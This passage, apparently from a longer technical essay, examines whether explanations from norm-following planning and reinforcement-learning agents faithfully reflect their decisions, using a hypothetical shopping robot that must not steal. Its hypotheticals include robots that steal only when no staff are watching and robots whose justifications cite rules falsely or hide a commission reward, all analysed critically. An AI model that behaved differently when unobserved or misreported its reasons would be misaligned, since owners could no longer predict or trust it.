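{(2, leave), (2, holding), (2, ¬bought)}

The difference comes from the operators, since the ban is a G rule and the goal is an F rule.

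More than one set can be minimal. In another of the paper's examples, the robot buys the item, and the evidence has to show that it never left while the item was still on the shelf. At two of the four time steps, either "it had not left" or "the item was not on the shelf" is enough, so there are four equally small sets. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) study sets from which no fact can be removed, a slightly weaker condition than having the fewest facts. In their tests on six real-world event logs, the median size was four to six facts in the cases where they could list every set. But some cases had more than a thousand sets, and in about two thirds of the cases the program ran out of time before listing them all. An agent that presents one such set as "the" evidence may have had many others to choose from.

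Fionda and colleagues also study the smallest changes to a record that would reverse the verdict. For the theft above, there are three: the robot does not leave at step 2, is not holding the item, or has bought it. Their method does not check whether anyone could bring these changes about. The robot had no money, for example, so it could not have bought the item. The alternatives in the 2020 algorithm come from the planner, so they are always trips the robot could have made.

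Minimal evidence shows that a trip broke a rule, but not how that happened. It is meant for a listener who understands the rule and hasn't seen the trip. A listener who also knows how the system works may need far less. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, give the example of a biased program that shares a resource between two users. Once the first user has made a request, the second can never get access. To prove from the record alone that the second user never got access, we would need a fact for each of infinitely many time steps. If we know how the program works, we need only the fact that the first user made a request at time 0. That fact also better explains why the second user never got access.

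### Why the robot did not leave with everything

For this question, ψ is the statement that there is at least one item with which the robot never leaves:

ψ = ∃o G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o))

This is true of the actual trip, because the robot never leaves with the watch. It could have been false, because the robot is able to steal. In step 3 the planner therefore looks for the best trip on which the robot leaves with both items. The robot can afford only one, so it must either buy one and steal the other, which scores (1, 0), or steal both, which scores (2, 0). The better score, (1, 0), is still worse than the actual trip's (0, 1) because the first number takes priority. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules".

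The user can then ask how the robot would have done it. In the published dialogue, it would have picked up both items, bought the watch and left without paying for the glasses. On the actual trip it bought the glasses, so buying the glasses and stealing the watch would have been closer to what it did. But both alternatives have the same rule-violation score, (1, 0), and the algorithm looks for the alternative that best satisfies the rules, not the one most similar to the actual trip. When the user asks why the alternative would have been worse, the robot therefore compares stealing the glasses with going home without the watch.

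### Why the robot bought the glasses

Here ψ is "the robot buys the glasses", and the alternatives are all the trips on which it doesn't. On the best of these, the robot buys the watch and leaves, which has a cost of (0, 1), the same as the actual trip. The robot answers that it could have avoided buying the glasses "and that would not have broken more important rules". When questioned further, it describes the trip on which it buys the watch and adds that it would then have failed to bring home the glasses.

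This answer is valuable because it contains no invented reason for a choice that the rules left open. Kasenberg and colleagues mention that a designer can add objectives with lower priority than all the rules, such as a small penalty for every action, which would make the robot take the shortest of the best trips. This penalty would not break the tie here, because buying the watch takes just as many actions.

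The same reasoning applies to the sentence "I did not take the watch because stealing is forbidden." In the papers, no user asks the robot with money for one item, "Why did you not leave with the watch?", but we can work out its answer. The best trip on which it leaves with the watch is the one on which it buys the watch, so the result is again a tie. The robot would answer that it could have left with the watch without breaking more important rules. It would cite the ban on theft only if the question ruled out buying the watch.

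*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) criticises an approach based on temporal logic rules for recognising only questions of the form "why A?", when users also need to ask "why A rather than B?". The 2020 query language can express many such questions, provided that the user puts both halves into the formula. "Why did you buy the glasses rather than the watch?" becomes a question about why the robot never left having bought the watch and not the glasses:

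ψ = G ¬(leave ∧ bought(watch) ∧ ¬bought(glasses))

The criticism is still fair, because people often don't state the alternative. When they don't, the algorithm always chooses the alternative that the robot's rules favour most.

### From the comparison to a sentence

The comparison in step 3 is exact, but the robot's sentences are less so. To turn a formula into English, the program moves the negation to the front, makes one predicate the main verb, attaches the others with "while" and "which", and drops "eventually". Kasenberg and colleagues do this only for a small part of the formal language and doubt that every formula has a coherent English version.

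Even the simple shop rules lose some meaning when the robot states them. When asked what rules it follows, the robot replies that it must leave the store "while holding everything". The program words costly variables as if they meant "every", because "as many as possible" would have made the sentences too complicated. Taken literally, the reply describes the all-or-nothing rule, which would have given the robot no reason to buy anything.

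The program uses a fixed template, the phrase about more important rules, whenever the actual trip is better than the alternative. If a user asked why the robot bought anything at all, the robot would answer that the alternative would have broken more important rules. But the violations on the best trip without a purchase come to (0, 2), which means it would have broken the same rule for two items instead of one. The user can discover this by asking what would have been worse about the alternative, because the program answers that question with the actual violations.

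Translation in the other direction, from English to a formula, can also fail. In the 2020 paper, the formula for the question about leaving with everything begins with ∀o instead of ∃o. It means the robot left with nothing, which is false, and step 1 would have rejected it. The published answer fits the formula with ∃o, so this is probably a misprint. But if a parser made the same mistake, the robot would correctly answer a different question from the one it was asked.

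### What the comparison guarantees

Let T be the set of all trips that the robot could have made, and let τ be the one it made. We can write τ ≽ σ if τ satisfies the rules at least as well as σ. The guarantee for an alternative query is:

τ ≽ σ for every trip σ in T on which ψ is false.

No trip in T on which ψ is false satisfies the rules better than the trip the robot took. This follows solely from the assumption that the robot acted optimally, since an optimal trip is at least as good as every trip in T, including those on which ψ is false. Kasenberg and colleagues state this assumption and conclude that the robot need not consider the case in which the alternative is better.

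The guarantee follows from optimality alone, so the robot could give it without computing any alternative. Planning again is still useful because it shows whether the best alternative, τ′, is worse than τ or equally good. If τ′ is worse, ψ is true on every optimal trip, so any exact planner with the same rules in the same shop would have made ψ true, however it broke ties. If τ′ is equally good, ψ is false on at least one optimal trip, so the rules did not settle the matter. An answer with "but" therefore means that the rules required ψ, and an answer with "and" means that they only allowed it.

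The robot computes τ′ only when somebody asks. While planning the trip, it did not need to single out the theft of the glasses and compare it with its plan. The answer is still faithful, because value iteration had already taken the penalties for theft into account for every state, and the explanation uses the same rules, priority order and model of the shop. The ban also counts against the alternative because the alternative would be theft.

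The comparison also works well for decisions with more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the owner has added the rule against carrying more than one item, with the same priority as the ban on theft. Leaving with both items would break both rules, and the robot will name both if the user asks which rules it would have broken. But if the user asks why that would have been worse, the program looks for a minimal list of violations that outweighs those of the actual trip. Violating either rule is enough, so the robot may name only one.

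### Asking what the robot would do under other rules

To answer a "why" question, the robot keeps its rules fixed and considers a different outcome. It can also test whether a rule was necessary by removing the rule and seeing what outcome follows. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which a user can say "suppose" to remove a rule hypothetically, and the robot then plans a new trip without it.

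In the example, the user supposes that the robot did not have to leave with everything. The robot replies that it would have left the store without breaking any rules. This shows that it had to buy something because of its goal of bringing items home. Removing the ban on theft in the same way would confirm that the ban was necessary for leaving with only one item.

Users can also change the robot's actual rules, which makes its answers harder to interpret. In one dialogue, the user tells the robot after the trip that it must not leave the store. When the user then asks which rules it broke, the robot includes the new one and reports that it left the store. That rule did not exist while the robot was shopping, so it can't have influenced what the robot did there. A justification has to refer to the rules in force at the time of the decision, so a program that allows such changes needs to keep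 a record of the old rules.

New rules automatically take priority over all earlier ones, although Kasenberg and colleagues suggest the robot might instead show the user what it would do with the rule at different priorities. They also warn that malicious users could remove moral norms, and propose allowing only trusted users to remove them or making some norms impossible to remove.

### What people made of the dialogues

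Kasenberg and colleagues tested how people react to such explanations by recruiting participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 89 of whom provided usable data. Participants read five short dialogues and rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it made decisions, and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way.

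The dialogues came in three versions. The first was the system's actual output. The second used brief answers the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative was impossible." The third had the same content as the first but inserted the formulas almost literally, with phrases such as "eventually leave the store and holding thing".

Participants rated the actual output better than both other versions for what the robot was communicating and for how it made decisions. The version accounted for about 25% of the variance in the first rating and 28% in the second. The effect on trust was smaller, at 12%. Participants trusted the robot more with the actual output than with the literal formulas (p = 0.004), but the difference from the brief answers was not quite significant (p = 0.060). The 2019 paper nevertheless reports that the study confirmed its hypotheses that participants would trust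 the robot more with the actual output than with either other version.

Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) warn against taking the study as support for the explanation algorithm itself. All three versions used the same algorithm and differed mainly in how they worded its results. The study measured understanding and trust, but could not have measured faithfulness, because participants saw only text. One of the brief answers was clearer than the actual output about the connection between the glasses and the watch, since it stated that the robot had bought the glasses "for no rule-related reason".

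## What the planner's guarantee depends on

The explanation algorithm takes as input the robot's rules with their weights and priorities, the model of the shop, the actual trip and the user's question. It then plans again without inspecting the computation that chose the trip. Given the two shop rules and a trip made by the robot that learned to avoid alarms, it would justify that trip in the same words.

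The program's answers are therefore faithful only if the trip came from a planner that optimised those same rules. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that it did, so their program has one answer for alternatives worse than the actual trip, another for equally good ones, and none for better ones.

### A robot that plans two steps ahead

Bringing home the glasses takes three actions: pick up, buy, leave. Suppose a robot has the same two rules as before, but its planner considers only the next two actions. Its designer has also added the small penalty for every action, ranked below both rules, so that it prefers short trips. These are the plans that matter:

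| Plan | Items stolen | Items brought home | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pick up an item, buy it | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick up an item, leave | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The ban on theft rules out the last plan. The other two tie on both rules because neither takes an item through the door. The penalty breaks the tie, so the robot leaves at once with nothing.

The owner asks, "Why didn't you buy anything?" If the explanation algorithm uses an exact planner, it finds the trip on which the robot buys one item and leaves. That trip scores (0, 1) and the actual trip scores (0, 2), where the first number counts stolen items and the second counts items left behind, so the alternative is better. The answer that buying something would have broken more important rules would therefore be false. The program's other answer, that buying something would not have broken more important rules, is literally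 true, but the program uses it to report a tie, and there is no tie. An owner who heard it would conclude that the rules allowed either choice, when they required a purchase.

If the two-step planner also does the replanning, the best plan it finds that includes a purchase is to pick up an item and buy it. The rules rank this plan equal to leaving, so the robot reports a tie. The report accurately describes the decision, because the rules did not separate the two plans when the planner compared them, but it is wrong about what the rules required.

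The result is worse if the owner asks a slightly different question, "Why didn't you leave with anything?" The only two-step plan that fits is theft, so the robot answers that it could have left with something, but doing so would have broken more important rules. The ban did keep the robot from taking an item, because without the ban it would have picked one up and walked out. The justification meets all four conditions for citing a rule, yet it suggests that the owner's rules prevented the robot from bringing anything home.

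A justification like this is faithful to the procedure if it correctly describes the comparison that produced the action, and correct about the rules if it correctly identifies which possible trip ranks highest under them. The difference is easy to miss because an exact planner with an accurate model gives justifications that are both.

Some researchers ask only that an explanation be correct about the rules. In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) argue that a plan is justified if it proves at least as good as what the user would have done. They want users to try alternatives and compare the results. This may well be enough for someone who has to approve or reject a single plan. But a plan that the planner found by luck can pass the same test, and then the comparison is a poor guide to what the robot will do in the next shop.

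Better alternatives do turn up in practice. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) answers users' questions by adding a constraint and planning again, and it reports that such comparisons can reveal that the original plan was not the lowest-cost one. One planner it used, SMTPLAN+, returns one of many possible plans without guaranteeing the best. The interface described in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* handles this better than a fixed sentence could, because it shows the two plans side by side and lets the user see whether the alternative has a lower cost.

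### A wrong model of the shop

Even an exact planner can give a false explanation if its model is wrong. Suppose the shop has halved its prices and the robot could now afford both items, but its model still contains the old prices. It buys the glasses and leaves. Asked why it didn't buy both, it answers that this was impossible. The answer is faithful, because the model did rule out the purchase, but it is false, because the robot could have afforded both at the shop's actual prices. As with Othello, only the mistaken belief, here about the prices, can explain the action.

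If the robot learns the new prices on its way home and replans with them, it finds a trip that costs (0, 0). Like the two-step robot, it now has a better alternative to what it did, although this time its planner searched everything. To explain the decision, the program needs the model the robot had when it decided, as well as the rules then in force.

Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the agent fully understands how its environment works, and they leave to future work the case of agents that are still learning. They also suggest that dialogue could help a robot correct its model. When the robot says "It was impossible for me to buy everything," an owner who knows about the sale can object and start such a correction.

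### Chance

The planner can handle actions with uncertain results by looking for the policy that satisfies the rules best on average. The explanation algorithm can't handle such actions, because it compares the actual trip with one alternative trip, and an action with uncertain results can lead to many possible trips.

Suppose the robot sometimes drops its purchase on the way out, the glasses one time in ten and the watch two times in ten, and a dropped item stays in the shop. Buying the glasses leaves 1.1 items behind on average and buying the watch leaves 1.2, so the robot is right to buy the glasses. If it drops them on this trip, the trip scores (0, 2). The decision then seems to be a mistake compared with buying the watch and getting it home, which scores (0, 1). A fair comparison would use the averages, but these may not satisfy a user who asks what happened on this trip. Kasenberg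 and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to explain a trip that broke the rules badly because of "bad luck".

Priorities among rules make this harder. Suppose an unpaid item has a one-in-a-million chance of catching on the robot's arm whenever it carries a purchase through the door. Buying something then means 0.000001 stolen items on average, compared with none if the robot leaves empty-handed. Because the rule against stealing has priority, no number of purchases can make up for that difference, and the planner chooses to leave with nothing. If the robot explained that a purchase would have broken a more important rule, it would name the rule that decided its choice, but the explanation would be false for 999,999 trips in a million. One lesson that Kasenberg and colleagues list from Tim Miller's survey is that probabilities probably don't matter in explanations. The probability would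 matter here to the robot's owner, who might prefer to accept the risk.

### Tie-breakers that no answer mentions

When the rules rank the glasses and the watch equally, something else has to decide between them, which may be a reward that ranks below all the rules, like the penalty for every action. The comparison behind an explanation covers only the rules, so such a reward could decide every tie without appearing in any explanation.

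Suppose the robot's manufacturer earns a commission on glasses and has added that commission as a reward with the lowest priority. The robot brings home glasses every time. When asked why it bought them, it answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. This answer is correct about the rules and gives no false reason, but most owners would take it to mean that the choice was arbitrary. The fix is simple in an exact planner because the program already has the reward. When the rules tie, it can compare the rewards below them and name the one that made the difference.

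A lowest-priority reward is harmless to the rules as long as it chooses only between trips that are equally good. The two-step robot shows how approximation removes this protection. Its planner could not tell a promising start from a wasted trip, so it treated them as a tie, and a penalty meant to save a few actions cost the owner a pair of glasses. The shorter the search, the more such false ties there are to break. (A learned reward that competes with the rules on equal terms raises further problems, which come later.)

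### Reporting how far from optimal a decision may be

Designers can't simply require exact planning, because its running time grows quickly with the number of rules. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* notes that planning with actions that take time is intractable in general. Adding numeric quantities makes the problem undecidable, so no program can solve every case.

A planner that can't search everything may still be able to work out how wrong it could be. Many planners build a search tree, which starts from the current situation and branches with every action and every result the planner has considered. Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, bound the error from the unexplored part. Let V be the true value of a policy, V̄ the value that comes from the explored part alone, R the largest reward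 or penalty possible in one step, and pₜ the probability that the first t steps stay inside the explored part. Then

|V − V̄| ≤ R Σ (1 − pₜ), summed over the remaining steps.

At step t, the possibilities the planner has not explored have a total probability of 1 − pₜ, and they can change the value by at most R times that amount. This bound holds with certainty and shrinks as the search goes on. Barenboim and Indelman add it to existing planners with little extra computation, but those planners need the actual probability of each result, not just a simulator.

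The planner in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) keeps a lower and an upper bound on each action's value. It discards any action whose upper bound falls below another action's lower bound, and it stops when one action's lower bound exceeds every other action's upper bound. If time runs out first, it returns its best guess, the bounds, and a flag marking the guess as uncertified.

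Massas and Indelman also allow for a wrong model. Their planner assumes only that the true probabilities lie within a given distance of its own, and it chooses the action with the best worst case. They tested it on Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice with holes, where the agent actually slipped 5% of the time. Planning 11 steps ahead, it still scored close to the maximum when its model used a slip rate of 50%. At 60% it became too cautious and did worse. The time per decision stayed at 5 to 6 milliseconds as the number of states grew from a hundred to over a million. In the comparison, though, Massas and Indelman set the allowed distance to match the model's actual error, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar shop would have to guess the distance.

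Such bounds could repair the robot's answers. In a shop without chance, the robot knows the value V(τ) of the trip it made. What it may not know is the value of the best trip on which ψ, the property the user asked about, is false. Let L and U be the lower and upper bounds on that value:

- If U < V(τ), every alternative is worse, and the robot can safely answer that the rules required ψ.
- If L > V(τ), a better alternative exists, and the robot has to admit it.
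- If L = U = V(τ), there is a real tie.
- Otherwise the search has not settled the question.

The two-step robot falls under the last heading. Its two steps don't rule out that buying an item leads to bringing it home, so it should answer that it doesn't know whether a purchase would have been better. The bounds must cover the whole trip, because a planner that treated every trip as over after two actions could certify leaving at once as optimal. The published bounds also concern a single numerical reward, so a robot with ranked rules would have to compute separate bounds for each priority.

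Even then, the bounds only protect the robot from false claims about what its rules required. They don't identify the considerations that led it to its choice.

### Explaining from the search itself

Another option is to save a record of the search and answer from that. The two-step robot's record would contain the three plans in the table. A faithful answer would be that, within two steps, buying did no better than leaving, and leaving took fewer actions. The owner would learn from this that the planner needs to search further ahead.

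Records from larger systems are much harder to read. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) runs many simulations from the current situation. Each simulation follows actions that have done well so far, while sometimes trying neglected ones. It adds new situations to the tree and updates the average value of every action along the path. The finished tree may be deep in some places and almost empty in others. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) identifies only a handful of approaches to explaining such trees.

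One of them comes from An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*. Their planner assigns passengers to the vehicles of an on-demand transport service, and a dispatcher can ask why a passenger did not get a different vehicle. The program turns the question into formulas of computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL for futures that branch. In CTL, AG means "at every later point on every branch". The formula

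AG (t_est ≤ t_d + t_a)

states that the passenger's estimated arrival is never later than the requested time t_d plus an allowed delay t_a. The program checks the saved tree, first for violations of hard constraints such as the number of seats and then for lateness. A typical answer reports that the vehicle would be late about 10% of the time, by 19 to 27 minutes.

The evidence comes from the search that made the decision, which is a clear advantage over replanning. But the planner chose by a weighted sum of requests served, pick-up times and drop-off times, so a delay found in the tree may be real without having changed the choice. The 10% is also a share of the situations in the tree. Because the search mostly explores promising branches, that share need not equal the chance of a delay.

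When asked about an option that the search neglected, the program runs extra simulations and bases its answer on them. An and colleagues have good reason to do this, because a branch with few simulations provides little evidence about the option. The new evidence makes the answer about the option more reliable, but the planner didn't have it when it passed over the option, so it can't be the reason for that choice. A faithful answer would add that the planner had hardly examined the option before deciding.

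In a survey of 82 people, the program's answers scored higher than a map or a picture of the search tree for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. Participants also rated how well each kind of answer conveyed the planner's accuracy. Answers from the original search and answers from extra simulations did about equally well, with overall averages between 3.96 and 4.08 out of 5, but none of these ratings measures faithfulness.

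Later systems use language models to handle freer questions. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each question into logic and variables, computes the evidence from the tree, and has a language model write the answer. In a test on 620 questions, Llama 3.1 scored 26% on its own and 68% within the framework on FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency. OpenAI's models rose from 42% to 72%. The logic clearly helps, but a good deal of inconsistency remains.

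Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, leave out the logic and have Llama 3.3 explain the recorded tree directly. They asked it 21 questions about Frozen Lake and checked whether each answer mentioned the chosen action, the action the user had asked about, and the evidence on risk. Fifteen answers passed every check that applied.

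An answer can mention all of this and still be wrong. In the example that Lu and colleagues print, the model explains why the agent moved left. It gives the risk of moving left as 58.4%, but the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. It concludes that the agent moved left partly because the risk was lower, which is false if the 34.1% figure is right. A program could catch this by comparing every number with the saved tree. It would be harder to catch that the answer begins by saying the agent moved left because that action had the highest average value, then presents risk as a separate reason.

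## Agents that combine rules with learned rewards

The shopping robot's planner ranks every extra reward below its rules, so a reward can only decide between trips that the rules rank equally. Many agents don't limit rewards in this way. Some combine their learned rewards with a penalty for breaking a rule and choose the action with the best total, so a large enough reward can outweigh the rule. Others choose by learned rewards alone, and a separate layer of rules can block the choice. In both designs, an agent may obey a rule because of the rule itself, a learned reward, or both.

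### Four robots that leave the watch

In an example with invented numbers, four robots have each bought the glasses, have no money left and are deciding whether to take the watch. Leaving the watch behind carries a penalty of 1. Taking it without paying carries a penalty of w + d, where w is the penalty the designer attached to the rule against theft, and d is a penalty the robot learned in training for taking things while staff are watching. Staff are watching all four robots, and each leaves the watch because its w + d is greater than 1.

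To find out what the rule contributed, we can set each penalty to zero in turn:

| Robot | w | d | Cost of taking the watch | If w were 0 | If d were 0 | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | takes it | leaves it | necessary and sufficient |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | takes it | takes it | necessary only |
| C | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | leaves it | takes it | neither |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | leaves it | leaves it | sufficient only |

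Any of the four robots could say, "I did not take the watch because stealing is forbidden." This would be true and complete for Robot A. It would also be true for Robot B, but it would leave out that the rule would not have been enough without the staff. It would be false for Robot C. The rule added 0.4 to the total penalty for theft, but the learned penalty was enough by itself, so the rule belongs to no minimal sufficient set of reasons. Robot D had two sufficient reasons and can correctly cite either, although its owner might wrongly conclude that it would have taken the watch without the rule.

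When no staff are present, d is 0. Robots A and D still leave the watch, but Robots B and C take it. To predict how a robot will behave unobserved, an owner therefore needs to know whether the rule was sufficient. Knowing that the rule was necessary doesn't help, because it was necessary for both A and B, which behave differently here.

The table also depends on how much reward a robot loses by leaving the watch behind. If it lost 3 instead of 1, Robots A, B and C would steal the watch in front of the staff. Robot D would still leave it, but only because its two penalties add up to 3.5, so the rule would now be necessary but no longer sufficient. A robot that adds up penalties will steal when leaving the item would lose it more reward than the penalties total, and the sentence about stealing doesn't mention this.

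### Penalties in practice

Strict priorities would avoid this, but they can keep an agent from doing its job, as in the example of the one-in-a-million risk of an accidental theft. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, describe the same problem in more complex environments, where an agent may neglect its task and all its lesser norms to avoid slightly increasing the risk of breaking the most important one. They train agents to play the arcade game Pac-Man with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agents may accept slightly worse compliance with an important norm if this greatly improves compliance with a lesser one.

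Their method, the normative restraining bolt, describes each norm by a formula for breaking it. For the watch, this would be

F (leave ∧ holding(watch) ∧ ¬bought(watch)).

An automaton follows the agent's behaviour and detects when the formula comes true. The agent's reward for that step is then

R′ = R − Σ rᵢ, summed over the norms it has just violated,

where R is the reward for the task and rᵢ is the penalty for norm i. The automaton then resets so that it can detect the next violation.

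In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalise violations of a norm instead of rewarding compliance. They do this because an agent complies with a norm even when the norm requires nothing of it, so an agent rewarded for compliance may drag out its task to collect more rewards. For example, a shopping robot rewarded for not stealing might never leave the shop. It could truthfully say that it was staying because of that reward, although the ban on theft doesn't require it to stay.

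Someone still has to choose the size of each penalty, which was at first done by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats every norm as a separate objective, so that an algorithm can work out penalties that respect a given order of priority. According to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), the paper proves that an agent which learns optimal behaviour will minimise violations as long as the norms don't conflict. However, the algorithm needs a fairly small environment. For their larger version of the method, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler instead try different penalties and look for ones that produce a compliant agent. The size of a penalty found this way may have little to do with how serious anyone thinks the violation is,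 so the agent shouldn't cite it as a measure of seriousness.

A trained agent of this kind also has no w or d to set to zero. The 2026 paper uses two learning methods. The deep Q-network estimates a single value for each action that combines the task reward and the penalties, while proximal policy optimization adjusts a network that outputs the probability of each action. To find out what either agent would do without a norm, the designers would have to retrain it without the penalty, and the new agent might differ from the old one in other ways.

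### Keeping the rewards apart

One solution is to keep the rewards separate from the start. In reward decomposition, as Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, the designer divides the reward into meaningful components, and the agent learns a separate value for each. The value Q_c(s, a) is the total future reward of type c that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, with later rewards counting for less. The agent adds these values,

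Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the components c,

and chooses the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action a₁ to action a₂, it reports the difference in each component:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

Suppose Robot B works this way, and its owner asks why it left the watch instead of taking it. Compared with taking the watch, leaving it scores −1 for the lost watch, +0.4 for the rule and +0.9 for the staff. The total is +0.3, so the robot leaves the watch.

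An agent with many components would produce a long list, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation. Its first part is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. For Robot B, this set contains both the rule (0.4) and the staff (0.9), because neither alone outweighs the loss of 1. The second part is the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why every advantage in the first part is needed. For Robot B, this set contains only the loss of the watch, because 1 is more than the 0.9 that remains without the rule.

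The method also gives a correct reason for each of the other robots. It cites the rule for Robot A and the staff for Robot C. Robot D has two equally small sufficient sets, {rule} and {staff}, and the method chooses the one with the larger total, so it cites only the rule. If the two penalties were swapped, it would cite only the staff, although both reasons would still be sufficient. Someone who acts on the single reason given may find that the decision stays the same, like the family that failed two conditions for public housing. When there are only a few components, a program could easily list every minimal sufficient set instead.

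There is good reason to think these explanations are faithful, because they use the same numbers that the agent added up to make its choice. But those numbers can be wrong about what will happen. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. The agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall instead of stepping up to take it. The component for gold predicted that the agent could still fetch gold from among the cliffs, whereas taking the treasure would end the game. HRA trains each component as if it alone were going to choose all later actions, so the prediction included gold from a trip that the agent never made. The agent did walk into the wall because of the expected gold, but the expectation was false. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that such explanations can mislead, and an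 owner who took this one as a forecast would be misled, but it also allowed them to find the fault.

They correct the fault by training every component on the action with the best overall total. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r_c and reaches state s′, the method moves Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺),

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total in s′ and γ is the discount on later rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the component values become correct if the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In the grid, which was small enough to calculate the true values, the average error of their network version fell to nearly zero.

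In a second test, the agents had to land a simulated spacecraft. The corrected method learned to land safely, but its explanations showed that the penalty for crashing had little influence on its decisions, even close to the ground. Auxiliary rewards for flying slowly and staying near the landing pad, the kind designers add to guide learning, determined its decisions instead. With HRA, some penalty components had large positive values, even though a penalty can only subtract. This happened because later updates amplified a small error from early in training. If the component for the ban on theft had a similar error, it could count in favour of theft.

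### What the components leave out

An explanation based on correct values can still omit a rule that affected the decision. Suppose Robot A also loses 0.01 in reward per action, and its owner asks why it left the shop rather than picking up the watch. Each option's value is calculated as if the robot follows its usual policy afterwards, which, after picking up the watch, is to put it back and leave. Neither option leads to theft, and both leave the watch behind, so their values differ only by the 0.02 lost for two extra actions. The explanation from reward decomposition is therefore that the robot left at once to save two actions.

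Without the ban, though, Robot A would have picked up the watch and walked out with it. The ban affected the decision by changing what the robot expected to do next, so it doesn't appear in the comparison between the two actions. To find out about the ban, the owner would have to ask about the whole trip, for example why the robot didn't leave with both items.

A component's name can also be misleading, because reward decomposition shows which component determined a decision but not what a learned component responds to. The designer may call d the penalty for being watched by staff, but if a neural network computes it from camera images, the network may respond to uniforms, bright lighting or the counter by the door. Reward decomposition would correctly show that d kept Robot C from taking the watch, but the robot would cite the staff even if the network had responded to the lighting. Or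 suppose the network learned from people's ratings of shopping trips, and some of the raters disapproved of theft. Part of d would then penalize theft, as the rule does, so setting w to zero would not remove all of the robot's aversion to stealing.

### A layer that blocks actions

The other way to combine rules and rewards is to leave the learned policy as it is and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call the program that does this a shield. Its designer writes the rules in linear temporal logic and supplies a rough model of the environment. An algorithm uses these to work out in advance which situations are safe, meaning that the agent can keep obeying the rules whatever the environment does. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead out of the safe situations. It can enforce prohibitions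 such as the ban on theft, but not goals such as bringing items home, which are left to the learned policy.

The shield may block an action that breaks no rule at the time, because the action could lead to a violation later. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. One rule forbids the tank to overflow, and another requires the inlet valve to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Up to two litres flow in every second, so the shield won't allow the valve to open when the tank contains more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, the block depends on both rules, because without the valve rule the controller could open the valve for one second and close it again. A justification that cited only the overflow rule would therefore be incomplete.

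A shield can act before the learned policy, giving it a list of permitted actions to choose from. It can also act afterward, replacing the action the policy proposes only if that action is unsafe. Both arrangements prevent theft, but they differ in when the robot can truthfully cite the rule.

Suppose the robot that learned to avoid door alarms also has a shield, which checks each action its policy proposes and replaces any that break a rule. In a shop where the alarm is broken, the policy proposes leaving with the unpaid watch and the shield stops it. If the program logs the proposal, the rule and the replacement, the log proves that the rule was necessary, because the robot would otherwise have carried out the proposal. The sentence about stealing is therefore faithful in this case. In a shop where the alarm works, the policy never proposes theft, so the log contains no override. The same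 sentence is false there, because the rule did not affect the decision, although it would have blocked a theft if the policy had proposed one.

When a shield acts before the policy, the sentence is true in both shops, because the rule has already removed theft from the list. But the rule was not necessary in the shop with a working alarm. To show this, the program would have to record not only the removed actions but also what the policy would have chosen from the full list.

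An override doesn't fully explain the action that follows it either. In the basic version, the shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. If it stops the robot at the door, the robot might put down the watch or the glasses it has paid for. The rule explains why the robot didn't leave, but not which item it put down. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a version in which the policy ranks several actions and the shield takes the first safe one. The learned ranking then explains the replacement, if at least one of the ranked actions is safe.

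### A supervisor that reasons about norms

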